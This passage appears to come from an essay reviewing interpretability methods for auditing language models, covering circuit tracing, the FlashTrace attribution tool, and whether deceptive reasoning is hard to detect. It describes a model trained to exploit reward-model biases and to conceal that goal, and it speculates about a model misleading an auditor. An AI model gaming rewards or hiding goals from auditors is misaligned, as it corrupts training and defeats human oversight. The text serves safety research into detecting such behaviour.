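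The argument against seeking full explanations is that even simple behaviour is extremely complicated. Lindsey and colleagues write that a model's mechanisms "can apparently only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the difficulty of interpreting the many small pieces left after dividing a model into features. They found a simpler geometric description of line breaking, but this took a lot of researcher time, and they expect the approach to be harder for concepts that don't lie on a known scale. Even if software writes 10,000 accurate summaries of these pieces, someone still has to combine them to explain why the model reached its conclusion.

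Coarser tools avoid much of this work by answering narrower questions. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) introduces FlashTrace, which estimates how much each part of the original input contributed to an answer after a long chain of reasoning. Older methods were slow on such chains and tended to attribute the answer to the model's own intermediate text instead of the input. If a recommendation depended heavily on an irrelevant remark by the user, a tool like this could reveal that dependence without describing any features, but it wouldn't show what the model did with the remark.

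For long reasoning, coarser tools look like the better starting point today. An auditor could use them to narrow 10,000 tokens to a few dozen, then build circuits for those. This works only if the coarser tools catch the important tokens, which none of these studies tested on deceptive reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues think their own method is very likely to miss important computation, so a safety audit that finds no problems should only slightly reduce concern about a model.

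### Whether deceptive reasoning is difficult in the same way

The argument about scale assumes that the reasoning most worth checking is difficult, but most evidence about circuits and difficulty comes from sentences, sums and facts. How hard something is for human readers is a poor guide to how hard deception is for a model. Nested clauses strain human memory, but a model can attend to every earlier word. Conversely, people can see at a glance whether a word will fit on a line, but Claude 3.5 Haiku receives only tokens, so it has to count the characters, compare the count with the line width, and check the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues found that many attention heads have to work together just to represent the count accurately.

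Deceptive behaviour doesn't have to involve hard reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had also learned not to reveal this goal. One supposed bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Asked for a one-line poem, the model usually added such a verse. Suppressing features related to the biases lowered the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

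The main feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, whatever the topic. Training had tied the model's goal to its role as an assistant, so the model didn't need a long calculation to determine when to pursue it. Researchers who choose inputs by difficulty when looking for suspicious circuits would have no reason to start with one as simple as a one-line poem.

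The model also pursued the same goal through different circuits. When it recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, the features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly. Ordinary cooking features provided most of the support, probably because training had directly rewarded mentioning chocolate in recipes. An auditor who had found only the circuit for the poem could not have used it to explain the soup recommendation.

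Other kinds of deception could be much more demanding. To mislead an auditor over a long conversation, a model would have to track what the auditor knew and keep its false claims consistent. That might require larger circuits, more written reasoning or both. Venkatesh notes that nobody has shown whether the differences between attention types extend to deception or goal-directed reasoning.

Researchers could test this more directly with a model trained to have a hidden goal. They would compare circuit size between answers that serve the goal and ordinary answers, using prompts of the same length and circuits of the same faithfulness. But a goal that researchers trained into a model may have a simpler circuit than one that a model developed on its own.
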